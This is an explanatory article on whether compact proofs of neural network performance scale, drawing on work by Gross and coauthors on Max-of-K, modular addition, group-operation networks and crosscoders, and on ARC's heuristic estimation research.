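# Do compact proofs of neural network performance scale?

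## What Gross and coauthors proved, and how they measure proof length

A compact proof of neural network performance guarantees that a particular trained network achieves at least a certain score on a task, and checking the proof takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process, so nobody knows in advance what procedure the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. Engineers usually measure performance on a sample of inputs, which gives a good estimate of the average but no assurance about rare inputs outside the sample. A proof covers those inputs too.

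In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how some very small networks operate and used that knowledge to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Their proofs are much shorter than a proof that checks every input. Whether a similar approach can work for networks of realistic size is in dispute. The worry is that a proof for such a network would either be far too long or guarantee almost nothing.

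### The network and the task

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose 4 because it was the largest K for which they could feasibly run a network on every possible input.

The networks are very small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, which are fragments of words in a language model and integers here. It turns each token into a vector (of 32 numbers here, the network's width), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. In a full-sized transformer, attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP layers, which transform each position separately. The Max-of-K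 networks have one attention layer with a single attention head, and no MLP layer. Their matrices add up to 8,320 weights.

The head works from the last position in the sequence, whose token is the query token. It computes a score for every position, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The head outputs an average of what it reads from each position, weighted by those fractions. A final matrix converts the result into 64 numbers, the logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the token with the largest logit.

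With only one layer, it is possible to multiply the weight matrices together and read the whole network as three tables of 64 rows by 64 columns. The QK circuit holds the score that each query token gives to each token in the sequence, and so decides where the head attends. The OV circuit holds what attending to a given token adds to each logit. The direct path carries the query token straight to the logits, around the head. Leaving aside some small terms for position:

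logits = softmax(QK scores) × OV + direct path

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is under 2.5% of the possible inputs. Average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%, and the networks worked in much the same way. In the QK circuit, the attention score rises steadily with the size of the token and hardly depends on the query token. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a token three below the maximum gets roughly a fortieth of the maximum's attention. The OV circuit copies the attended token, so attending to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other. Copying becomes unreliable for tokens below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 8,000. The direct path and the position terms contribute almost nothing. When the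 researchers deleted the position term from the attention scores, average accuracy moved from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### The theorem and the length of its proof

So far this is ordinary interpretability, a description that fits the measurements. To turn it into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues start from a general form of theorem:

E f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

Here M is the network, t an input sequence, l the correct answer to it, f a score for the network's output, E the average over some distribution of inputs, and b the score the theorem guarantees. In the Max-of-K experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all sequences are equally likely, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. This form of theorem also allows other scores and distributions.

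A proof of such a theorem has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running C on a particular trained network gives b. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability work, describes C as a verifier program that takes in the weights together with an explanation of the network, and the explanation may come from any other method. A mistaken explanation makes b low, but the bound is still valid because Q holds for all weights.

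Gross told Filan (2025) on the AXRP podcast that C is a function in the programming library PyTorch and Q is a pen-and-paper argument, though both could be done in a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof). Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close that gap but leave this to later work.

Strictly speaking, the whole proof is Q together with a complete record of running C on the network. Q is the same for every network of the given design, and the list of weights alone is much longer than any reasonable Q, so the record makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, needed to run C. They also work out how this number grows with vocabulary size and input length. They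 measure tightness as the ratio of b to the true accuracy.

Proof length includes the computation needed to check a proof but leaves out the work of finding it. For example, some of the shorter proofs below rely on a table of numbers that, computed in the obvious way, takes longer to produce than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues think this computation would be easy to speed up, but however long it takes, only storing and verifying the table count toward proof length.

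Gross explained to Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every data point. The network itself may stay the same size or even grow. For example, someone could rewrite a layer as a much wider one in which only a few units are active on any input. This would lengthen the description of the network but reduce the work on each input, so the record could shrink.

A crude way to shorten a proof, which requires no understanding of the network, is to run the network on fewer inputs and accept a looser bound. Running it on no inputs proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is vacuous. Running it on half of the inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves that accuracy is at least 50%. The bound rises linearly with proof length until it reaches the true accuracy. The hypothesis behind the experiments was that interpretability can give a tighter bound than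 this method at the same proof length.

Gross and colleagues use a method they call pessimal ablation. Interpretability researchers commonly test an explanation by ablation. They disable the parts of the network that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, then check whether the network still performs well. In a pessimal ablation, those parts are set to whatever values would hurt performance most. If the network would still answer correctly, the unexplained parts cannot matter, and there is no need to examine them input by input.

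### From brute force to sub-cubic proofs

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, which fall into three families. The brute-force family has a single strategy, which runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact, 99.92% on average, and the proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) FLOPs.

The cubic proof, also a single strategy, takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Gross told Filan that this first step down needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by paying attention to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error. That token is the maximum, but the proof doesn't need to explain how the head finds it.

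The proof must still bound the error without checking each sequence. To do this, Gross and colleagues use the network's actual attention scores. In the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, the maximum is 40, the query token is 12, and 5 and 9 are distractors. They show that the pull towards any given wrong answer with both 5 and 9 present lies between the pull with two 5s and the pull with two 9s. So if the network is right on the sequences with a repeated distractor, in the worst possible order, it is also right on the mixed one. A simpler proof could assume that all the attention falls on the worst value, but this gives an accuracy bound of 0%, because a head that ignored the maximum would answer wrongly.

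So the proof has to consider only the maximum, the query token, one distractor and the number of times the distractor appears. It is called "cubic" because three of those range over the vocabulary, so the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, as well as the square of the input length. Suppose that the maximum is 40, the query token is 12, and the network passes the check for each of the 40 possible distractors from 0 to 39. These 40 checks establish the right answer on 3 × 40², or 4,800, sequences. The proof also computes the component tables once and reuses them, so each case needs very little new arithmetic. These shortcuts lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee by about five percentage points, because it has to allow for worst cases that the network seldom or never meets.

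The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic. To get below the cube of the vocabulary size, a proof can't go through every combination of maximum, query token and distractor, so it has to use facts about how the head finds the maximum. Attention drops steeply as tokens get smaller, so once a distractor is far enough below the maximum, its exact value hardly matters. The proof therefore sets a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and uses a single worst case for all distractors at least that far below the maximum. It counts sequences with a closer distractor as wrong, which gives up about 6.9% of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. The proof also treats the direct path and the OV circuit separately, although they belong together. It finds the direct path's worst contribution over all query tokens and adds that once, instead of adding the direct path to the OV circuit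 for each pair of maximum and query token.

Adding the worst cases of two quantities can give a bound far below the true minimum of their sum. Suppose one quantity equals y and another equals −y. Their sum is always zero, but the sum of their minimums can be a large negative number, because each minimum uses a different value of y. The researchers address this with what they call the mean+diff trick. They split one quantity into its average for each y and a remainder, then add the average to the other quantity before finding the minimum. This works well when the remainder is small, and they knew from the interpretation which remainders would be small. The trick raises the basic sub-cubic proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the proof takes about 2²¹ (two million) FLOPs with or without it.

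Further strategies replace the QK circuit, the direct path or both with simpler approximations, and must then bound the resulting error. With a technique the researchers call the max row-diff trick, the accuracy bounds in the main results range from 67.5% down to 28.3%. With a cruder limit on the error, the strategies that approximate the direct path guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is vacuous. The approximations save few or no FLOPs on a network this small, and would be worthwhile only with a larger vocabulary or width. The lowest bounds result from structureless noise, small leftovers in the weights whose combined effect is hard to limit without a lot of computation.

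### Longer inputs

The main problem with brute force is that the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the input, because each added token multiplies the number of possible sequences by the vocabulary size, here 64. To see whether the shorter proofs avoid this growth, Gross and colleagues trained more sets of networks on Max-of-5, Max-of-10 and Max-of-20 and applied the same proof strategies to them.

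| K | True accuracy | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic FLOPs | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic FLOPs | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| 5 | 99.90% (sampled) | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 2²² | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.88% (sampled) | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 2²³ | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% (sampled) | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

Nobody ran the brute-force proof for K above 4, so the accuracies in those rows are estimates from samples, and the FLOP counts are what a full run would take. At K = 20, a full run would take about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In conversation with Filan, Gross roughly compared it to training GPT-4, which is a large underestimate. The cubic proof for the same networks ran in under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

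The counting rule shows how this is possible. With a maximum of 40 and a query token of 12, the same 40 checks that covered 4,800 sequences of length 4 cover about 10³⁰ sequences of length 20 in which the maximum appears once before the query. The rule also suggests one reason the bound weakens. If one of the 40 distractors fails its check, the proof fails to cover about 5% of such sequences at K = 4 but more than a third at K = 20, because a longer sequence has more positions where the failing token could appear.

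For this kind of network, understanding how it works removes the exponential growth of proof length with input length, but the bound gradually becomes less tight. Proof length still grows with vocabulary size, though more slowly. When Gross and colleagues doubled the vocabulary to 128 at K = 10, the cubic proof became about eight times longer and its bound fell from 91.4% to 88.2%. Gross mentioned 50,000 tokens to Filan as a plausible vocabulary for a large network, and the cube of that is over 10¹⁴.

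These experiments do not test how proof length grows with the size and depth of the network. Every network has one layer and one head, and the whole analysis depends on multiplying the weights out into a few tables, which an MLP layer would prevent. The slides for the conference presentation, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), list computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers among the problems still to solve. In the paper's appendix on scalability, Gross and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the approach can scale to larger models. In their view, much of the answer depends on whether mechanistic interpretability itself will scale, and they do not offer a general solution to that problem.

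## Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

When Gross and colleagues subtract their explanation from the weights of the Max-of-K networks, small leftovers with no known pattern remain. This structureless noise is almost harmless, but proving that requires either doing a lot of computation or accepting a much lower guaranteed accuracy.

### The noise in the attention scores

The clearest case is the QK circuit, the table of attention scores. The researchers call its main part EQKE because it is the product of four matrices: the token embeddings E (64 rows by 32 columns), the query matrix Q and the key matrix K (both 32 by 32), and E again.

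Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices. In a rank-one matrix, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Each piece's singular value measures its size. Across the 151 networks, the first singular value of EQKE averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first piece captures the head's preference for larger tokens. Gross told Filan that replacing the whole circuit with this one piece probably improves the network's performance.

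The guarantee, however, concerns the network as trained, in which the other pieces are not zero. Multiplying out the four matrices would show exactly how large those pieces are. With vocabulary size v and width d, the multiplication takes a number of operations proportional to v²d. That number is trivial for this network, but it would be about 2.5 trillion with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000. Gross and colleagues looked for checks that grow only as vd² (50 billion in the same example) or vd (50 million). A check that grows as vd grows in line with the number of weights, so a much shorter one is hard to imagine.

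The proof first removes as much structure as possible from EQKE by stripping the leading directions from each of its four matrices. This splits EQKE into 35 rank-one products, which take little compute to calculate exactly, and one product of four leftover matrices whose entries look like random draws from a normal distribution. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the proof needs an upper bound on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of that last product. In the network examined most closely, the largest difference is actually 1.85. On the same scale, increasing the token by one adds about 7 to the score, so the noise is too small to make the head prefer a smaller token.

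To limit this difference without multiplying everything out, the researchers use the max row-diff trick. For two matrices A and B, the difference between entries i and j in row r of the product is

(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = Σₖ Aᵣₖ (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

and the trick replaces the right-hand side with something at least as large:

Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest entry in row k of B − smallest entry in row k of B)

The proof calculates the spread of each row of B once and reuses it for every row of A, but contributions with opposite signs then no longer cancel. Suppose a row of A is (1, 1) and the two rows of B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product is (0, 0), so the true difference is zero, but the trick adds the spreads and gives 2 + 2 = 4. For a product of four matrices, the proof can apply the trick repeatedly, and the bound can get looser each time.

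Gross and colleagues compared several other methods on the same network. The Frobenius norm in the last row is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Method | Computation grows as | Limit on the row difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 (exact) |
| Max row-diff trick after multiplying some of them | vd² | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | vd² | 10.7 |
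| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | vd² | 43 |
| Max row-diff trick throughout | vd | 97 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix, multiplied together | vd | 2,732 |

A limit of 5.67 is equivalent to less than one step in token size, but a limit of 97 is equivalent to about 14 steps. With a limit of 97, a proof can show that the maximum gets more attention than a distractor only if the distractor is at least 14 or so below it. Only about two sequences in five have a gap that wide between the maximum and everything else. This rough count is close to the actual average guarantee, which is 31.6% when the proof handles the noise in vd time, compared with 67.5% when it does so in vd² time.

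In exchange, the proof shrinks from about 2²² to 2²¹ FLOPs. The saving on this check would be much greater in a larger network. But the researchers found no similar shortcut for the OV circuit, so the length of the whole proof still grows as v²d.

The tightness of the bound also depends on the quality of the explanation. Proofs that replace EQKE with a rank-one approximation tend to give tighter bounds for networks in which EQKE is closer to rank one. For one family of these proofs, the ratio of EQKE's first two singular values accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

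### Typical and worst-case error

The limits loosen quickly because a proof that ignores signs can't account for terms that cancel, and the resulting overestimate compounds with each matrix multiplication. Suppose two matrices have entries of 1 or −1 with random signs, and their inner dimension is 32. Each entry of their product is a sum of 32 terms, most of which cancel, so its typical size is √32, or about 5.7. A proof that ignores the signs has to allow for all the terms lining up to give 32, so it overestimates the typical size by a factor of about 5.7. A product of four such matrices takes three multiplications, which raises the factor to (√32)³, or about 181.

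In the real network, the usable limit that takes the least compute is 97 and the true value is 1.85, a factor of about 52. The gap is narrower partly because 1.85 is the largest difference in the table, not a typical one. In the simple calculation, the factor also grows with the network's width. At a width of 1,024, each multiplication contributes a factor of 32, so three contribute a factor of about 33,000.

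Better interpretability does not obviously help with this. An explanation describes structure that exists, but a proof must rule out any hidden structure in the unexplained parts of the network that would make their errors add up. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't compound across layers. If they are right, researchers could understand a network well by ordinary standards and still have no short proof of its performance.

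Some of the noise also comes from parts of the network that are useful on other inputs, so they can't simply be deleted. Gross illustrated the problem to Filan with random vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so circuits that use different directions barely interfere. But certifying this for a particular set of vectors means calculating the dot product of every pair, or about 1.25 billion dot products for 50,000 vectors. According to Gross, a faster certificate would require either solving open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the vectors by a systematic rule that limits their overlap in advance, which ordinary training does not do.

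### Why not multiply the matrices?

The shortcuts are unnecessary on networks this small, because the basic sub-cubic proof multiplies out EQKE and gives a tighter bound with no more computation. Filan made a more general version of this objection to Gross, that even in a very large network, multiplying a few matrices takes little computation compared with running every input.

Matrices with no nonlinearity between them can be multiplied out into one table that is valid for every input. A nonlinearity between them prevents this. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the table depends on which units the input switches on, and a layer of 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Filan suggested, and Gross confirmed, that considering all the ways the nonlinearities might interact is then equivalent to running the network on all the inputs.

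EQKE is therefore a stand-in for a harder problem. The true error is easy to calculate, so the researchers can measure how much precision each shortcut loses. But EQKE can't establish that noise is a serious obstacle in practice, because noise is an obstacle here only under the computation budget the researchers set themselves. Evidence of a practical obstacle has to come from networks with nonlinear layers.

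### How random is the noise?

Replacing the leftovers with random numbers shows what happens when they really are random, because the altered network satisfies that assumption by construction. Strictly, though, the result proves nothing about the original network.

Gross and colleagues tried this on the four leftover matrices of their main network. Over 100 random replacements, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations above that average, so the noise has some structure. The errors tend to be larger for larger tokens. The researchers suggest that this pattern survives training because a large maximum is more likely to be far above the next-largest number, so a little noise in its score does less harm.

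For this network, assuming pure randomness gives an error estimate of 1.31, which is about 30% too low. That is much closer than the limit, which is 52 times too high, but the researchers know how close it is only because they could also compute the exact error.

### Replacing the proof with an estimate

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax the worst-case guarantee to one about typical behaviour. Filan proposed doing this by computing a random selection of the entries in the product of the four matrices and, if all of them are small, inferring that the rest probably are too. A single entry takes little compute because it requires carrying only one row through the multiplication.

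A random sample of the table's entries limits how many entries can be large, but not how large the largest is. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all small, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the table's entries are large. For EQKE, that could still be about 40 of the 4,096 entries. That many may be acceptable for a claim about average accuracy, but not for a guarantee about every input.

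Gross thought the approach was promising and had been looking for someone to work on it. One complication is that different paths through a network share matrices, so their estimated errors may not be independent, and a proof would need some way to combine them. Gross had not worked through the details, and started with proofs partly because the theory of what counts as a proof is much more settled.

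A heuristic argument is an estimate made by assuming that unexplained quantities are independent, and it is revised if someone points out a connection between them. For the random signs above, the estimate for a typical entry would be 5.7, whereas the proof has to allow for 32. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, is the main developer of this approach.

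Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the advantage such an estimate can have. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million samples, while direct testing would take about 10¹⁸. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could guarantee only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, because the conditions might always occur together. If they do, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

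A mistaken explanation can only loosen the bound of a compact proof, but it can push a heuristic estimate in either direction, because ARC does not require its estimator to check the explanation it receives. ARC instead aims for accuracy on average over the randomness of training, partly because some facts have no short proof. For example, if a training process tries many sets of weights and keeps an extremely unlucky one, an explanation can include this fact but may be unable to demonstrate it.

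ARC's target is a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same computation. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0, but the algorithm runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. It may include those 100 outputs in its estimate, but it may not assume that the remaining inputs behave the same way.

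### ARC's results on random networks

ARC has since achieved this for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input. The algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. It updates the cumulants with a simple formula at each matrix multiplication, and at each nonlinearity it uses an approximation that drops the smaller terms.

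Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest precision tested. These comparisons count FLOPs, and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

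The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, it had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. A sample of that size would almost always miss such events.

These results bear on Gross's answer to Filan. ReLU layers prevent a proof from multiplying the matrices together, but an estimate that doesn't have to cover the worst case can get through them with little compute. However, the accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, and trained weights are not random. Even the leftovers in EQKE, which look random, were four standard deviations away from random.

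The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update an explanation after each step of training to identify which unusual statistics the algorithm should track. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights.

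Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) make a similar concession in their physics-based research agenda, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They propose to use renormalisation, a set of methods for describing a physical system at different scales, to limit the influence of fine detail in a network. They would prefer a strict limit but regard a probabilistic one as the realistic goal.

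In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director estimates a less than 50% chance of finding explanations of trained networks with manageable resources, and about a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The director notes that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but no one can yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

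## Extending the proofs to nonlinear layers and language models

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP layer, so proofs about them avoid the main difficulty. Gross and various coauthors have since tried the method on two kinds of small network with an MLP layer, and then on a small language model.

### Modular addition

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. The sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network is a one-layer transformer whose attention the researchers fixed at equal weight on both numbers, followed by an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Brute force is easy because there are only 3,481 possible inputs, but they wanted to know whether a proof could deal with the MLP layer without running it on all of them. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this layer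 and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by trying every input.

At frequency k, the network represents the number a as a point on a circle at the angle ka. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum. The MLP layer has to double this angle, and the last matrix then gives the highest logit to the answer c whose angle kc matches. The main network does this at four frequencies.

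Yip and colleagues found out how the doubling works. Each neuron has an input angle φ, which sets the direction it responds to most, and an output angle that is almost exactly 2φ. The input angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons therefore approximates an integral, taken over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

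The proof then only has to bound the error between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2, which is linear and can go into a table, and |x|/2, which needs the integral. For |x|/2, the curve is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. So within each rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the neurons and gives a total that holds for every input. Brute force takes time proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of weights in the layer. The researchers aimed for the number of inputs *plus* the number of weights, which is about as long as it takes to read everything once.

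In the main network, the proved limits on the error range from 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. Any limit under 100% is non-vacuous, because always guessing zero would give an error of 100%. But the true errors are only 3% to 5%, so the proof overestimates them by a factor of more than ten, again because it doesn't account for cancellation. A rectangle that is too tall often sits near one that is too short, but the proof adds both errors as if they had the same sign. Gross said on AXRP that the researchers know which points the network samples, but not why those points give such a good approximation.

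This bounds the error in one step of the calculation but does not guarantee any particular accuracy for the network. For example, it leaves out a weaker second frequency that Yip and colleagues found in most neurons. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, and the main frequency barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The second frequency makes up for this. Yip and colleagues leave to future work a bound on the logits that includes every term.

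### Group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees of accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their main task uses the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units and 14,400 possible inputs.

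Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors, and applying a rearrangement to a set only shuffles the vectors within it. The simplest set for S₅ has five evenly spaced vectors. In an idealised network with exactly this structure, changing the input only relabels the outputs. If the idealised network gets one input right by a certain margin, it gets all 14,400 right by the same margin, so running it once is enough to check them all.

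The proof uses the explanation to build this idealised network and measures its margin. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that bound. The computation grows with the square of the group's size, while brute force grows with the cube. For a group of 120 rearrangements, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

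The average guarantee over 100 trained networks was 50.4%, but about half had a guarantee close to 100% and the rest had 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation, for example because some of the expected pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

The researchers also wrote a proof based on one of the earlier explanations, that each neuron responds in the same way to all the rearrangements in certain subsets. It guaranteed 0% for every network. The explanation is accurate, but it leaves so much about the weights unspecified that the worst case is very bad. Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a less pessimistic proof might have given a better bound. A tight bound is strong evidence for the explanation.

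Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and think it needs automated tools to be practical. Some of the work carries over between tasks. Gross said on AXRP that the methods for bounding the difference between two matrices in Max-of-K worked exactly the same way for modular addition and group operations, and that nearly all the computation in the proofs goes into such error terms. But the explanation of the nonlinear layer was specific to each task.

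Filan suggested to Gross that these tasks might also be unusually easy, because group theory is the study of symmetry and language is not obviously symmetrical. Gross replied that the useful kind of symmetry is more general. If a network treats synonyms alike, for instance, a proof can merge cases that differ only in the choice of synonym.

### A proof built from a crosscoder

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which has Gross as a corresponding author, sets out a way to avoid writing a new proof for each model. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's activations at many layers at once. The description is a list of features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable meaning, such as the word "loved" in a story. Only a few features are active on any token. Each layer has a decoder matrix that turns the same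 feature strengths into an approximation of that layer's activations.

A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has one. The recipe bounds the model's loss, which is a measure of error, so here the proof needs an upper bound. In the simplified setting of the paper, the loss is the distance between the model's final activations and the correct output. By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than a detour, so:

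loss ≤ distance from the model's output to the crosscoder's approximation + distance from the approximation to the correct output

Calculating the second distance takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. The proof also uses the crosscoder's feature strengths without checking how it produced them, because wrong strengths can only loosen the bound.

To limit the first distance, the proof works through the model one layer at a time. Let εₗ be the limit on the crosscoder's error at layer l. Then:

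εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. The new error at this layer, tₗ, is the difference between what the layer would produce from the crosscoder's approximation of its input and the crosscoder's approximation of its output.

The proof splits tₗ again. It assigns each feature a typical effect on the layer's output that depends only on that feature's strength, so the effect can be computed in advance. One part of tₗ is the gap between these separate effects and the crosscoder's approximation of the output. The other part is the interaction error, which arises because a nonlinear layer's response to several features together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone.

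For MLP layers, the researchers bound the interaction error by keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron. Its true output is ReLU(1) = 1, but the dominant feature alone would give 3, an error of 2. In general, the error is at most the sum of the sizes of the other contributions, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. This bound can greatly overestimate the error. If a third feature contributes 2, it cancels the −2 and the dominant feature alone gives the right output, but the sum used in the bound rises from 2 to 4.

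### How the error grows with depth

The recursion multiplies an early error by the Lipschitz constant of every later layer. If each constant is 2, an error that enters before 12 layers can grow by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, so an initial error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 41. Each layer also adds new errors, which grow in the same way through the layers that follow.

In a real model, an error is unlikely to point in the direction that each layer magnifies most, but the proof has to allow for it, just as the Max-of-K proofs had to allow for structureless noise lining up. The error bound can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, and Gross told Filan early in the project that he expected the bounds to deteriorate very quickly. By accepting this growth, the recipe keeps the length of the proof proportional to the number of layers instead of exponential.

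### Results on a small language model

The researchers tested their measure of interaction on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-block language model that writes simple children's stories. Their main crosscoder has 1,536 features, twice the model's width. The bounds are non-vacuous for single MLP layers but vacuous for the full model.

Part of the full proof is also missing. The explicit formula covers only MLP layers. The researchers' partial analysis of attention suggests that strong interactions between features are rare. They have not yet examined layer normalisation, which rescales the activations.

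In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The researchers added a training penalty on contributions from the other features. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss (the crosscoder's error in approximating the activations), to 80% with an increase of about 20%, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. The trade-off was similar in Pythia language models with up to a billion parameters.

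The concentration also shows up in the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced a layer's activations with the crosscoder's version and measured how much of the model's performance remained, compared with deleting the MLP layer's contribution. When they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it achieved with all its features, while one trained with a mild penalty retained 63%.

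With a stronger penalty, the features preserve less of the model's performance than one would expect from the reconstruction loss. At the setting that gives an 80% dominant share, the full set of features preserves only half as much performance in the second layer as it does without the penalty. The share that the ordinary crosscoder preserves also falls, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, so much of the looseness in later layers would remain even if the proof tracked every error perfectly.

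Some networks also need several features per neuron. When the researchers applied the penalty to a modular addition network, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network combines a sine and a cosine, and the network needs both.

### Is the proof shorter than brute force?

On AXRP, Gross estimated that the crosscoder proof would replace running the model on every token with two main calculations. The first goes through the dataset, using only about as much computation per token as one or two layers of the model. The second checks the interactions between features, and takes about as much computation as running the model once for every pair of features, regardless of the size of the dataset. Gross and Filan tried to work out which would take more computation, but did not settle it. Gross said the crosscoder might not save any computation, which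 would be "at least slightly embarrassing for the approach".

This rough estimate uses round numbers and is not Gross's own. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, and the dataset has 15 trillion tokens. Gross's formula for the first calculation multiplies the dataset size by the width and the vocabulary size, which gives a billion operations per token, or about 1% of brute force. The second calculation takes as many operations as brute force when the number of features squared is 15 trillion, or at about 3.9 million features.

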